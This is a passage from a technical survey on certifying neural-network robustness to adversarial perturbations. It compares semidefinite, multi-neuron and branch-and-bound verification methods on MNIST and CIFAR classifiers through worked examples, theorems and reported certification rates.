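The evidence for trained networks comes from a test of three networks on 1,000 MNIST images at ε = 0.1. Two had one hidden layer of 500 neurons. One of these was trained with a penalty on a bound on the gradient, and the other with Wong and Kolter's bound. The third network had hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50 neurons and was trained with PGD.

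| | Gradient-bound training | Wong and Kolter's training | PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error under PGD attack | 15% | 18% | 9% |
| Not certified by the SDP | 20% | 20% | 18% |
| Not certified by the linear program | 97% | 22% | 100% |

None of the networks had been trained for this SDP. On the first, switching from the linear to the semidefinite relaxation reduced the uncertified share from 97 to 20 percent. That comparison is fair because interval arithmetic gives the exact input ranges when there is only one hidden layer. In the last column, both methods used interval arithmetic for the deeper layers too, so a linear program with tighter ranges might have certified some images. Even on the network trained for the linear bound, the SDP certified slightly more images.

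Looseness does not explain all of the remaining gap to PGD. Under attack, the images that the SDP failed to certify had an average margin of 1.2, compared with 4.5 for the certified ones. Raghunathan and colleagues suspect that stronger attacks would cause some of the uncertified images to be misclassified.

The SDP took about 25 minutes per image on a four-core processor, compared with 5 minutes for the linear program. The SDP would therefore take more than 17 days to process 1,000 images. Without the range constraints for hidden neurons, it left more than 90 percent of the images uncertified.

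### When the relaxation is exact

A rank-one matrix corresponds to vectors that all lie along e. In the two-neuron example, x₂ was perpendicular to e. *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples* (Richard Zhang, 2020) uses this geometry to determine when the SDP is exact. It studies a modified attack, in which the attacker looks for the smallest change to the input that brings the network's output within a distance ρ of a chosen target.

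For a single ReLU with a target of 1 and ρ = 0.8, any output from 0.2 to 1.8 is acceptable. If the input starts at −0.2, the nearest input with an acceptable output is 0.2, at a distance of 0.4, and the SDP's bound is also 0.4. If the input starts at −1, the true distance is 1.2 but the SDP's bound is only 1.04.

The difference comes from the shape of the set of vectors x that can reach the target. Eliminating z leaves a region bounded by a hyperbola with its axis along e. The starting point lies on this axis, inside the curve, and the SDP solution is the nearest point on the curve. If the starting point is close to the tip, the solution is the tip itself, which is on the axis and corresponds to a real input. If the starting point is deeper inside, the side of the curve is closer, and the solution is off the axis. For a target of 1, Zhang shows that the relaxation is loose exactly when the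 starting input x̂ is zero or negative and ρ is at least 1/(1 + |x̂|) but less than 1.

He proves that the relaxation is exact for a whole hidden layer under similar conditions. It is enough that ρ is small compared with the smallest target output, the neurons' inputs start close enough to the target, and the weight matrix has linearly independent rows. The last condition means that the layer can have no more neurons than inputs.

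Adding a second layer usually makes the SDP inexact. Applying a ReLU twice gives the same result as applying it once, but the SDP for the two-layer version is weaker. With one layer, z has to lie in a ball around the target, and the point of the ball closest to the origin is on the axis. The extra layer replaces the ball with a region bounded by a hyperbola, where points off the axis can be almost as close to the origin as the tip is. Zhang tested this on a convolutional network for MNIST, using 1,000 pairs of images for each depth. The SDP reached an exact solution every time with one layer and never with two or more.

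These results do not make the SDP an exact verifier for networks with one hidden layer. A real attacker has no target output and only needs a wrong class to score higher. This corresponds to letting ρ go to infinity, where Zhang finds the relaxation generally loose. The two-neuron network, which has one hidden layer and a bound of 2.41, is a small example. An inexact bound can still be useful, since the SDP certified 82 percent of the images on the PGD-trained network with three hidden layers.

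### An exact convex problem that is still hard

Brown and colleagues identify the constraints that would make the relaxation exact. They write each neuron's input a as z − n, where z and n are nonnegative, so that the ReLU equation becomes zn = 0. In the SDP, these relations hold only on average over the scenarios, and the constraints must make them hold in each one.

This is easy for linear equations. If a quantity has to equal b, the SDP can require its average to equal b and the average of its square to equal b². The variance is then zero, so the quantity equals b in every scenario.

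Inequalities are harder to enforce. In scenario A above, n₁ is 1.71 − 2 = −0.29, although its average over both scenarios is positive. If every variable had to be nonnegative in every scenario, the product zn could average zero only by being zero each time, and each scenario would be a real run of the network. A matrix that can be decomposed into nonnegative scenarios is called completely positive. Brown and colleagues prove that optimizing over these matrices, with the network's equations and their squares as constraints, gives the exact minimum.

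This problem is convex, because averaging two completely positive matrices gives another one, yet it is also NP-hard. Convexity makes every local minimum global, but an algorithm still has to determine which matrices are completely positive, and testing even one is NP-hard. The reformulation shows what a tractable relaxation has to approximate, though it does not make verification easier.

The approximation that takes the least computation requires the matrix to have no negative eigenvalues and no negative entries, which are both easy to test. Such a matrix is called doubly non-negative. Every completely positive matrix is doubly non-negative, and the converse holds for matrices up to size four by four. Larger doubly non-negative matrices may have no decomposition into non-negative scenarios, so the bound can still be loose.

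In the two-neuron example, the new requirement excludes the matrix that gave 2.41. Both 1 + x₂ and n₁ are nonnegative in the real network, so the requirement forbids their product from averaging below zero. Over scenarios A and B, it averages −0.29. With x₁ = 1, the relaxation becomes exact. The first neuron's equation is then (1 + x₂)n₁ + n₁² = 0, and neither term can average below zero, so n₁ must be 0.

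Brown and colleagues compared the relaxations on 100 random networks with two inputs and ten hidden neurons. The doubly non-negative relaxation was often exact. The 2018 SDP, which lacks both the entrywise constraint and the squared network equations, was never exact, and its median gap was orders of magnitude larger. Removing only the entrywise constraint from the new relaxation produced relative errors of 243 or more. That version also lacked the neuron ranges that published SDPs include, so its errors overstate those of the published SDPs.

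### Why a fast solver needs a separate proof

Standard solvers can handle the doubly non-negative relaxation only for tiny networks. *(DNN)²* (Zhang, Papalia and colleagues, August 2026) uses the Burer-Monteiro shortcut, which replaces the n-by-n matrix with a product YYᵀ, where Y has only a few columns, in this case two. This reduces the number of variables from about n² to 2n, and YYᵀ never has negative eigenvalues.

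On 100 random networks of the size Brown and colleagues used, the result matched the exact answer in 95 percent of cases. The match persisted in somewhat wider and deeper networks, where the 2018 SDP became steadily looser. The relaxation was exact in all but two instances, and the solver found the relaxation's optimum in 84 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the network's shape. All these networks were tiny and had random weights. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the relaxation stays exact for larger, trained networks.

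The shortcut makes the problem nonconvex in Y, so the solver may stop at a point that is not the global optimum. The value there does not give the upper bound on z₁ + z₂ that we need to certify the two-neuron network. If the solver stops at a sum of 1.5, we know only that the relaxed maximum is at least 1.5. Treating 1.5 as the maximum would lead us to declare the network safe at a threshold of 1.9, where it is unsafe.

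A proof has to come from the dual problem. Its variables are multipliers, one for each constraint. For the two-neuron network, the right multipliers lead to an identity that holds whenever z₁ and z₂ satisfy their ReLU equations:

1 + √2 − (z₁ + z₂) = ((2 + √2)/4)(1 − x₁²) + (√2/4)(1 − x₂²) + (√2/4)(z₁ + z₂ − x₁ − √2)² + ½(x₁ − 1)² + (√2/4)(x₂ − z₁ + z₂)²

The first two terms on the right are nonnegative because the inputs lie between −1 and 1, and the rest are squares. So z₁ + z₂ is at most 1 + √2. Multiplying out the right-hand side and replacing z₁² with z₁(x₁ + x₂) and z₂² with z₂(x₁ − x₂) confirms the identity. As with the dual of the linear program, the bound is valid even if the multipliers are not the best ones.

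Slightly wrong multipliers can still give a valid bound. They may leave a remainder whose matrix has a negative eigenvalue, so that it is not quite a sum of squares. Chiu and Zhang (2022), in *Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations*, restore a valid bound by subtracting the eigenvalue's absolute value times an upper bound on the sum of the squares of all the variables.

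Chiu and Zhang apply the Burer–Monteiro shortcut to the 2018 SDP, using a factor matrix with at most ten columns. Their solver also returns multipliers. Under a mild condition, these either prove that the solution is globally optimal or show how to improve it. In their main example, an adversarially trained network facing attacks of limited Euclidean length, the method certified 76.2 percent of the images. PGD attacks showed that at most 77.4 percent could be certified. Methods based on the linear relaxation certified 20.9 percent, and a leading branch-and-bound verifier reached 67.2 percent before it ran out of time.

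The same approach does not carry over directly to the doubly non-negative relaxation. Its entrywise constraints allow many different multipliers at a single solution, and the ones the solver returns may fail to prove optimality even when the solution is globally optimal. Zhang and colleagues therefore search for multipliers that do prove it. In their tests, the search never certified a suboptimal solution. However, it requires solving an SDP as large as the one the shortcut was meant to avoid, so proving optimality is still slow even though finding a solution is fast. They note that the search can stop once it finds valid multipliers, and they leave a faster search to future work.

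### The size of network that SDP methods reach

Standard SDP solvers use interior-point methods, which approach the optimum from inside the feasible set. Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues (2020) report in *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* that the running time of these methods grows with the sixth power of the number of neurons and their memory use with the fourth. Chiu and Zhang report that an MNIST classifier with a single layer of 200 ReLUs already needs a 986-by-986 matrix, close to the limit of MOSEK, a leading commercial solver.

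Semidefinite relaxations also become harder to solve numerically as networks get deeper. Interior-point methods rely on strict feasibility, meaning that at least one allowed matrix has only positive eigenvalues. Ueda, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification*, measured how large the smallest eigenvalue of an allowed matrix could be for networks with 20 neurons per layer. For MNIST, the average fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁵ with two layers to 4 × 10⁻⁹ with eight. A solver using 512-bit numbers finished only 18 percent of the problems at ten layers and none at sixteen. The doubly non-negative relaxation, as Brown and colleagues state it, is never strictly feasible, because enforcing an equation together with its square always produces a zero eigenvalue.

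Ueda and colleagues changed the constraints and solved 88 percent of the problems on which existing methods failed. They also call the range constraints on hidden neurons unhelpful and harmful to feasibility. This is hard to reconcile with the 2018 experiment, in which the SDP certified almost nothing without those constraints. Ueda and colleagues' main experiments used images shrunk to 25 pixels, so the 2018 result is probably the better guide for ordinary classifiers.

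Boyer, Rambour and colleagues (2026), in *Fast SDP certification of neural networks*, speed up direct solution by splitting the large matrix into smaller ones for neighboring layers, removing the stable neurons, and handling all the wrong classes in one SDP instead of solving one for each. On an MNIST network with nine layers of 200 neurons, at ε = 0.015, they certified 71 of 100 images in about 84 minutes each. The 2018 formulation needed more than 13 hours per image. An earlier method that also splits the matrix took only 15 minutes per image but certified 56. On a network with nine layers of 100 neurons, however, that earlier method certified 41 images and the new one 25.

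The new method is most useful when there are many classes. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the network correctly classified only 139 of the 1,000 images tried. The method certified 121 of those 139 at ε = 0.001, taking 35 minutes per image.

Running the SDP only on inputs that a faster method fails to certify can save time. This is safe because one valid proof is enough to certify an input. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki and Adibi, 2026) reports an MNIST test in which running a linear program first reduced the total time from 156 to 72 minutes. The certified share also rose from 22 to 36 percent, partly because the SDP solver had failed to converge on some inputs.

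Larger networks require giving up interior-point methods. Dathathri and colleagues work entirely in the dual, so they can stop the solver at any time and still have a valid bound. They find the matrix's smallest eigenvalue without storing the matrix, by multiplying it by vectors. This takes a few forward and backward passes through the network, so memory grows in proportion to the number of neurons. For adversarially trained convolutional networks, they raised the certified share from 1 percent with linear relaxations to 88 percent on MNIST at ε = 0.1, and from 6 to 40 percent on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255.

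*SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) handles the largest networks in this line of work, with about 65,000 neurons and 2.47 million parameters. It reaches that size by using semidefinite relaxation only to tighten the linear bounds that CROWN passes backward. The method is for attacks of limited Euclidean length, which the boxes of ordinary bound propagation fit badly. Suppose (x₁, x₂) lies in a disk of radius 1 around the origin. For the function −ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂), bound propagation gives the lower bound −(x₁ + x₂)/2 − 1, which holds on the whole square around the disk. A formula derived from the SDP keeps the slope and raises the constant from −1 to −0.71, the best possible value on the disk. In n dimensions the constant's magnitude can shrink by a factor of up to √n, and the method adds only one parameter per layer.

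On Chiu and colleagues' largest CIFAR-10 network, SDP-CROWN certified 63.5 percent of 200 images in 73 seconds each, while α-CROWN certified 2.5 percent. PGD attacks gave an upper bound of 72.5 percent on the share that could be certified. Multiplying together the layers' Lipschitz constants, which takes almost no time, certified 47.5 percent. This worked well partly because Chiu and colleagues had retrained all their networks to have small Lipschitz constants. SDP-CROWN is faster than the full SDP but less tight. On the one network small enough for the full SDP, an MNIST classifier, SDP-CROWN certified 32.5 percent of the images in 2.5 seconds each. The full SDP took about 18 minutes per image and certified 53 percent, one point below the PGD upper bound.

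## Relaxing many neurons jointly: why the bounds stay inexact

The semidefinite relaxation links neurons through the products of their values. Linear constraints can also link neurons while keeping the problem a linear program, which is much easier to solve than a semidefinite program. Some methods relax several neurons of a layer together, and others relax one neuron together with the separate values that feed it. Both get past the limit that Salman and colleagues described in 2019, but their bounds are still inexact on some networks. A 2026 theorem shows that this is true of every relaxation that handles one layer at a time.

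### Constraints on groups of neurons

In the two-neuron example, the triangle relaxation is loose because the neurons' inputs, a₁ = x₁ + x₂ and a₂ = x₁ − x₂, fill only a diamond, while the triangles have to hold on the whole square around it. Singh, Ganvir and colleagues, in *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification* (2019), use the same two neurons to introduce k-ReLU, which relaxes k neurons at a time:

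1. Bound the inputs of the neurons in the group, and also their sums and differences. A pair needs eight such bounds and a group of three needs 26.
2. Divide the region that satisfies these bounds into 2^k cases, one for each combination of neurons that are on or off. Within each case every ReLU is linear.
3. Compute the convex hull of all the cases, which is the smallest convex set that contains them, and add its inequalities to the linear program.

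For the pair in the example, this produces one new inequality:

2z₁ + 2z₂ − a₁ − a₂ ≤ 2

Because 2·ReLU(a) − a equals |a|, this is the condition |a₁| + |a₂| ≤ 2, which describes the diamond. Since a₁ + a₂ = 2x₁, it also gives z₁ + z₂ ≤ 1 + x₁ ≤ 2. This bound equals the true maximum, while the triangle relaxation gave 3 and the SDP gave 2.41.

On an MNIST network with nine layers of 200 neurons, Singh and colleagues measured the volume of the box that bounds the outputs. Relaxing neurons jointly in pairs made the volume about 9 million times smaller than relaxing each one separately, and relaxing them in groups of three made it 1.5 billion times smaller. Because the box has ten dimensions, these factors correspond to an average side only about five times shorter with pairs and eight times shorter with groups of three.

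Relaxing a whole layer of n neurons this way would require combining 2^n cases, so the groups have to stay small. *PRIMA* (Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues, 2021) reports that computing the exact convex hull takes several minutes even for a single group of four neurons. Their method computes a slightly larger set, which is still a valid relaxation, in less than 50 milliseconds. They found that relaxing many overlapping groups of three made better use of this speed than relaxing larger groups.

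### Tighter inequalities for a single neuron

The triangle also discards information about a single neuron. It depends only on the total input a₁, although x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 and x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1 give the same total in different ways. Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, instead relax the neuron's output as a function of all the separate values that feed it, each within its own range. For z₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) on the square, the new upper bounds are

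z₁ ≤ 1 + x₁, z₁ ≤ 1 + x₂

The triangle's upper line, z₁ ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1, is only the average of these two bounds. The same method gives z₂ ≤ 1 − x₂ for the other neuron. Adding this to z₁ ≤ 1 + x₂ gives z₁ + z₂ ≤ 2, so the method is exact in the example too.

A neuron with many inputs can have exponentially many such inequalities, but most of them are unnecessary for any one bound. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues first solve the ordinary linear program, then find the inequality for each neuron that the solution violates most. This search takes time proportional to the neuron's number of inputs. They add those inequalities, solve again, and repeat the process three times. A faster version skips the solver and uses one of the new inequalities in place of the triangle's upper line during backward substitution.

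Joint relaxations and the new single-neuron inequalities recover different information. Suppose two neurons each compute ReLU(x) for x between −1 and 1, and the network outputs their difference, which is always 0. Any method that relaxes the neurons separately allows one to output 0.5 at x = 0 while the other outputs 0. A joint relaxation keeps them equal and gives the exact answer. The new single-neuron inequalities do not help here because each neuron has only one input.

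### How many more images these methods certify

Müller et al. and Tjandraatmadja et al. tested some of the same networks on the first 1,000 MNIST test images. The first network below has five hidden layers of 100 neurons each, was trained in the ordinary way, and was tested at ε = 0.026. The second is a convolutional network that was trained to be certifiable and tested at ε = 0.3.

| Method | Certified, ordinary training | Certified, trained for certification |
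|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly | 160 | 652 |
| Linear program with triangles | 201 | 743 |
| Tjandraatmadja and colleagues, fast version | 279 | 691 |
| Tjandraatmadja and colleagues, linear program | 429 | 771 |
| k-ReLU | 441 | 736 |
| PRIMA | 510 | 775 |
| Upper bound from attacks | 842 | 804 |

Tjandraatmadja and colleagues ran the two linear programs with the same code on the same machine, which makes them the clearest comparison. On the ordinary network, the new inequalities raised the number of certified images from 201 to 429 and the average time per image from 50 to 137 seconds. The fast version took 9 seconds and certified more images than the linear program with triangles, which no method within the 2019 framework could do.

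PRIMA's higher total comes partly from joint constraints and partly from exact mixed-integer search, which Müller and colleagues used in fully connected networks to tighten the ranges of second-layer neurons. PRIMA still left 332 of the 842 images undecided.

### The maximum of two numbers

A network can compute the larger of two numbers with one ReLU:

max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

If both numbers lie between 0 and 1, the largest possible output is 1. The triangle relaxation allows ReLU(x₁ − x₂) to be as large as (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2, so the output can be as large as (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2, which is 1.5 at x₁ = x₂ = 1. Because the network has only one unstable neuron, k-ReLU has nothing to group it with and also gives 1.5. The inequality of Tjandraatmadja and colleagues, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 1 − x₂, gives the exact bound of 1.

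Switching to a different network that computes the same function may tighten the triangle relaxation's bounds, but it cannot always make them exact. In *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, Baader, Müller and colleagues (2024) prove that for every finite ReLU network that computes the maximum of two inputs, there is a box of inputs on which the triangle relaxation gives an inexact bound.

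The proof uses a small box on the diagonal x₁ = x₂ in which each neuron either never switches or switches exactly on the diagonal. Such a box exists because the network has finitely many neurons. Within it, Baader and colleagues can collapse the whole network into a linear function plus a multiple of ReLU(x₁ − x₂) without loosening the triangle bound. To equal the maximum, the collapsed network must be x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), whose triangle bound has the error computed above.

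On a box with sides of length s, that error is s/2. The theorem guarantees an error on some box, but both the box and the error may be tiny. Baader and colleagues also cite an earlier, more encouraging result. For any continuous function on a bounded region and any chosen tolerance, some ReLU network approximates the function so well that even IBP bounds are within that tolerance on every box, though the network may have to be extremely wide.

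### A point that no input reaches

Relaxing every neuron of a layer jointly removes the error in the maximum function, and in any other network with one hidden layer. The output is then a linear function of that layer, so taking the convex hull does not change its minimum. With a second hidden layer, this argument no longer works. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2026), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, show this with a small network. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, and its first hidden layer computes

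u₁ = ReLU(−x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5)

u₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5)

The second hidden layer has four ReLUs, which compute the output |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|. For instance, |u₁ − 1| is ReLU(u₁ − 1) + ReLU(1 − u₁).

When both first-layer neurons are on, u₁ + u₂ = −2x₁ − 1, which is at most 1. These points fill a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). When only one neuron is on, its value can be as large as 2. The reachable set is the triangle plus two line segments, one along each axis from 1 to 2. On the triangle the output is 2 − u₁ − u₂, which is at least 1. On each segment, one value is 0 and contributes 1 to the output. The true minimum is therefore 1.

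The convex hull of this set is a larger triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). It contains the point (1, 1), halfway between (2, 0) and (0, 2).

| Input (x₁, x₂) | First hidden layer (u₁, u₂) | Output |
|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1) | (2, 0) | 2 |
| (−1, 1) | (0, 2) | 2 |
| (−1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 |
| None | (1, 1) | 0 |

Any convex relaxation of the first layer has to include (1, 1). Constraints on the later layers cannot remove this point, because each one links only neighboring layers and has to hold for every point that the relaxation of the first layer allows. The bound is therefore at most 0, and it is exactly 0 because a sum of ReLUs cannot be negative.

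Mao and colleagues turn the example into a theorem about the best layer-wise relaxation, which takes the convex hull of a whole layer at once. They prove that for any convex polytope of inputs and any number T, there is a ReLU network whose best layer-wise lower bound is at least T below its true minimum. (The "optimal layer-wise relaxation" of Salman and colleagues is weaker because it treats each neuron separately.)

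Part of this is only a matter of scale, since multiplying the output weights by T also multiplies the error by T. But Mao and colleagues also prove a scale-independent version, in which the interval between the computed bounds is more than T times as long as the true range of outputs. Similar constructions work for other activation functions, including sigmoid and tanh.

### Relaxing several layers at once

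A relaxation that covered both hidden layers of the example together would still include (1, 1), but only with an output of 2, the output at the tips of both arms. Its lower bound would be exactly 1. Mao and colleagues show that this approach can fail on a longer network. They insert layers that pass u₁ and u₂ on unchanged, until no single constraint covers both the part that produces the point (1, 1) and the part that uses it. The error can then be arbitrarily large again, whether the relaxation spans a fixed number of layers or any fixed share of them below 100 percent. If linear maps and ReLUs count as separate layers, the example has five, and lengthening it to 60 is enough to make a relaxation that spans 90 percent of the layers fail in this way.

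This network is artificial, and a verifier could delete the idle layers before it starts. The theorem shows only that no limited span is enough for every network.

Mao and colleagues call the result a "universal convex barrier" and conclude that it essentially rules out complete verifiers based only on convex relaxation. This conclusion is broader than the theorem, which does not apply to relaxations that cover all the layers together. They note that the convex hull of the whole network's behavior gives exact bounds. The completely positive program of Brown and colleagues is also convex and exact. Both are hard to compute.

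### Rewriting the network

In the paper's first positive result, Mao and colleagues show that for any network and any input polytope, another network computes the same outputs on that polytope and has exact bounds under the best layer-wise relaxation. They construct it by adding neurons to every hidden layer to carry a copy of the original inputs forward.

The result is correct, but this construction does not prove it, as their own example shows. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) come from the inputs (−1, −1) and (−1, 1). With the copies added, the convex hull still contains the midpoint, where (u₁, u₂) is (1, 1) and the copied input is (−1, 0). The real network produces (0.5, 0.5) on that input, but the relaxation does not enforce this, so the bound is still 0.

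A simpler change that does work is to replace the example's output f with 1 + ReLU(f − 1). The output stays the same because f is never below 1, and even IBP now gives the exact lower bound of 1 because a ReLU is never negative. One more neuron makes the upper bound exact in the same way. This doesn't help with verification, because choosing the constant requires knowing the true minimum.

It does affect how to read the paper's comparison with single-neuron relaxations. Mao and colleagues cite Baader and colleagues to say that these relaxations cannot match their result. But the theorem of Baader and colleagues is about networks whose bounds are exact on every box, while the rewriting result is about one input set chosen in advance. For one chosen set, the added neurons make single-neuron bounds exact too.

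The maximum function gives a fairer comparison, and a network can compute it for two inputs as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). A relaxation that considers x₁ and x₂ together bounds this network exactly on every box, which the triangle relaxation cannot do for any network that computes the maximum. Mao and colleagues extend the exact bound to the maximum of d inputs between 0 and 1 by taking the maximum of the first two, then of that result and the third, and so on. At each step the current maximum and the unused inputs fill a box, so the convex hull adds no fictitious points. For functions of one input, Baader and colleagues prove more generally that every continuous piecewise linear function has a network with one hidden layer that a joint relaxation bounds exactly.

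### Dividing the input

The second positive result divides the set of inputs into pieces without changing the network. If each piece is a convex polytope and its image stays convex after every layer, the best layer-wise relaxation is exact on that piece. The smallest lower bound across the pieces is then the true minimum over the whole set.

Three pieces are enough for the example. (u₁, u₂) fills the line segment from (0, 0) to (2, 0) on the inputs that turn the second neuron off, the segment from (0, 0) to (0, 2) on the inputs that turn only the second neuron on, and the small triangle on the rest. None of these sets contains (1, 1), and the bound on each is exactly 1.

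The number of pieces needed is at most the number of on-off combinations that occur, and it can be far smaller. For example, the network for the maximum of d inputs has 2^(d−1) combinations. The joint relaxation needs no division for this network, but Mao and colleagues show that a method that splits neurons into on and off cases and uses single-neuron bounds has to go through every combination.

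They also state that single-neuron bounds always require at least as many pieces as there are combinations, which is too strong. A single ReLU with an input between −1 and 1 has two combinations, but the triangle relaxation gives its exact range, 0 to 1, with only one piece.

### What the theorem means for trained networks

The negative theorems prove that for each relaxation there is a network on which its bounds are inexact, but they don't show that trained networks resemble it. Mao and colleagues limit their claim in the same way. The best layer-wise relaxation takes too much computation for layers of realistic width, so the available measurements come from weaker methods such as PRIMA.

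Those measurements depend heavily on how the network was trained. On the network trained for certification, PRIMA certified 775 of the at most 804 images that could be robust, so it missed no more than 29. On the ordinary network, the gap is much larger, at 332 undecided images. Some of them may be vulnerable to attacks that nobody tried, and relaxing more neurons together might certify others, so the gap is not evidence that the theorem matters in practice.

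Computing time can be a more immediate obstacle than the theorem. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* compares three ways of computing the initial bounds for the same verifier, on 344 robustness questions with a limit of nearly four hours each. The verifier settled 202 questions with single-neuron bounds. Adding joint constraints for two or three selected neurons at a time raised this to 301, but adding them for nearly all neurons lowered it to 94, mostly because the verifier ran out of time. On one of the six networks, however, the verifier settled all 36 questions with constraints on nearly all neurons, compared with 29 with the selective method and 10 with single-neuron bounds.

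## Branch and bound: exact answers by splitting the problem

If a relaxation is too loose, a verifier can split the problem into cases and bound each one separately. An unstable neuron is either on or off, and in each case its ReLU is a straight line, so the error from its triangle relaxation disappears. Branch and bound repeats this splitting only where the bound is still too weak. The best-performing verifiers all use branch and bound.

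### The algorithm

To prove that a margin stays positive, the verifier keeps a list of cases. At first the list contains only the whole problem. The verifier then repeats three steps:

1. Take a case from the list and use a relaxation to compute a lower bound on its margin.
2. If the bound is positive, discard the case, because it cannot contain a counterexample.
3. Otherwise, choose a neuron that is still unstable and add two smaller cases to the list. In one, the neuron's input is at least 0 and its output equals its input. In the other, the input is at most 0 and the output is 0.

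An empty list means that the property holds. Verifiers also run attacks such as PGD to look for a counterexample.

In the original two-neuron example, where the true maximum of z₁ + z₂ is 2, splitting with the triangle relaxation produces these bounds:

| Case | Upper bound on z₁ + z₂ |
|---|---|
| Whole problem | 3 |
| First neuron off | 2 |
| First neuron on | 3 |
| First neuron on, second on | 2 |
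| First neuron on, second off | 2 |

With the safety threshold at 2.5, the verifier discards the case in which the first neuron is off. The bound for the other case is no tighter than the bound for the whole problem, because at x₁ = x₂ = 1 the first neuron correctly outputs 2, but the second neuron's triangle still allows an output of 1 for an input of 0. After the second split, no triangles remain, so the bound is exact.

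By the same argument, the method is complete for ReLU networks, since it can keep splitting until every neuron has a fixed state. Ideally, it discards most of the 2^k possible combinations of states for k unstable neurons in bulk. If a network has 40 unstable neurons, discarding a case after three splits eliminates 2³⁷ combinations at once.

A verifier can also split the input set, which is practical when the network has only a few inputs. In the example, cutting the range of x₂ into four equal parts lowers the bound to 2.4, which is enough to verify a threshold of 2.5. But input splitting never brings the bound down to exactly 2, because any box around the corner x₁ = x₂ = 1, however small, contains inputs that turn the second neuron on and others that turn it off. Splitting on the neurons reaches 2 after two steps.

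### Which neuron to split

Which neuron we split can matter a great deal. In the variant used earlier to compare slopes, z₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 0.5) and z₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The true minimum of z₁ − z₂ is −1.5, and the linear program gives a lower bound of −1.75. If we split on the first neuron and keep the second neuron's range as it was, both halves still have a bound of −1.75. If we split on the second neuron, the bounds are −1.5 and 0, and the lower one equals the true minimum, so no further splitting is needed.

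The first neuron causes no error because the minimization pushes z₁ down, and the lower sides of its triangle match the ReLU exactly. Only the upper line is wrong, and the minimization pushes only z₂ up to it. Xu, Zhang and Du (2026) use this observation in *SART* to prove that the number of yes-or-no variables needed for the last layer's unstable neurons can be halved. If P ≠ NP, no such saving is possible in earlier layers.

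Those yes-or-no variables come from mixed-integer programming, the method behind Salman and colleagues' exact search. Each unstable neuron's variable q is 0 or 1, and the program requires

z ≥ 0, z ≥ a, z ≤ a + M(1 − q), z ≤ Mq

where a is the neuron's input and M is at least as large as |l| and |u|. Setting q = 1 forces z = a, and setting q = 0 forces z = 0. A general-purpose solver first lets q take any value between 0 and 1, then branches on the variables that come out fractional. If the constraints use −l and u in place of the two Ms, this first step is exactly the triangle relaxation. Mixed-integer verification is therefore also a form of branch and bound, with a linear program for every case.

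Xu and colleagues extend their saving to deeper networks by treating each hidden layer in turn as if it were the last. The resulting tighter ranges make some later neurons stable. Their verifier reduced the timeout rate by up to 40 percent compared with β-CROWN, a branch-and-bound method that runs on graphics processors.

### How α,β-CROWN bounds each case

The verifier α,β-CROWN, which won the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) in 2025 and 2026, computes bounds for each case by passing linear functions backward through the network, as CROWN does. This lets it do most of its work without solving linear programs, and it processes many cases in parallel on a graphics processor.

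The α in the name stands for the slopes of the lower lines, which the verifier improves by gradient steps. The best slopes differ from case to case. In the variant, the best slope for the first neuron is 0.5 before any split. Splitting on the second neuron changes it to 1 in the half where the second neuron is on and to 0 in the half where it is off.

The β stands for multipliers that account for the splits. Backward substitution ends with a linear function of the inputs, which the verifier minimizes over the whole box. That box includes inputs that do not belong to the case. Suppose we split the variant on its first neuron and take the half where it is on. Substitution gives

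z₁ − z₂ ≥ 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5

The smallest value over the box is −2.5, at x₁ = x₂ = −1, but on that input the first neuron is off. In this case x₁ + x₂ + 0.5 is at least 0, so subtracting any nonnegative multiple of it from the right-hand side leaves a valid lower bound. With the multiplier β = 0.5 we get

z₁ − z₂ ≥ x₂ − 0.75 ≥ −1.75

which is what the linear program gives for this half. Every split adds one multiplier. As with the slopes, the verifier can stop improving the multipliers at any time and still have a proof.

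### Cutting planes and domain clipping

A cutting plane is an extra linear inequality that removes fictitious points without removing any real ones. One example is the k-ReLU constraint, which made the bound in the original two-neuron problem exact without any split. Cuts can also come from the search. If the verifier has shown that no counterexample turns neurons 3 and 7 on together, it can impose q₃ + q₇ ≤ 1 in every remaining case. α,β-CROWN includes one such method, BICCOS.

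Splits and cuts do not directly tighten the ranges of the hidden neurons. Existing verifiers usually compute those ranges once, at the start, because a network has far more hidden neurons than outputs and recomputing every range in every case takes too long. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) introduced a faster way to update the ranges, which is now part of α,β-CROWN.

The simpler method uses the split to shrink the box of inputs. In the half of the variant where the first neuron is off, x₁ + x₂ ≤ −0.5. Since x₂ is at least −1, x₁ can be at most 0.5, and the same holds for x₂ by symmetry. On this smaller box, the second neuron's input ranges over [−1.5, 1.5] instead of [−2, 2]. Its triangle becomes thinner, and the bound rises from −1.75 to the true minimum of −1.5 without a second split. In the other half, clipping does not help because the constraint cuts off a corner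 of the square but leaves the enclosing box unchanged.

A version that needs more computation drops the enclosing box and applies the constraint directly to each neuron's range. With one constraint, the verifier optimizes a single multiplier, which it can do exactly by sorting the points where a coefficient changes sign. With several constraints, it adjusts one multiplier at a time. Clipping reduced the number of cases by as much as 96 percent on some problems.

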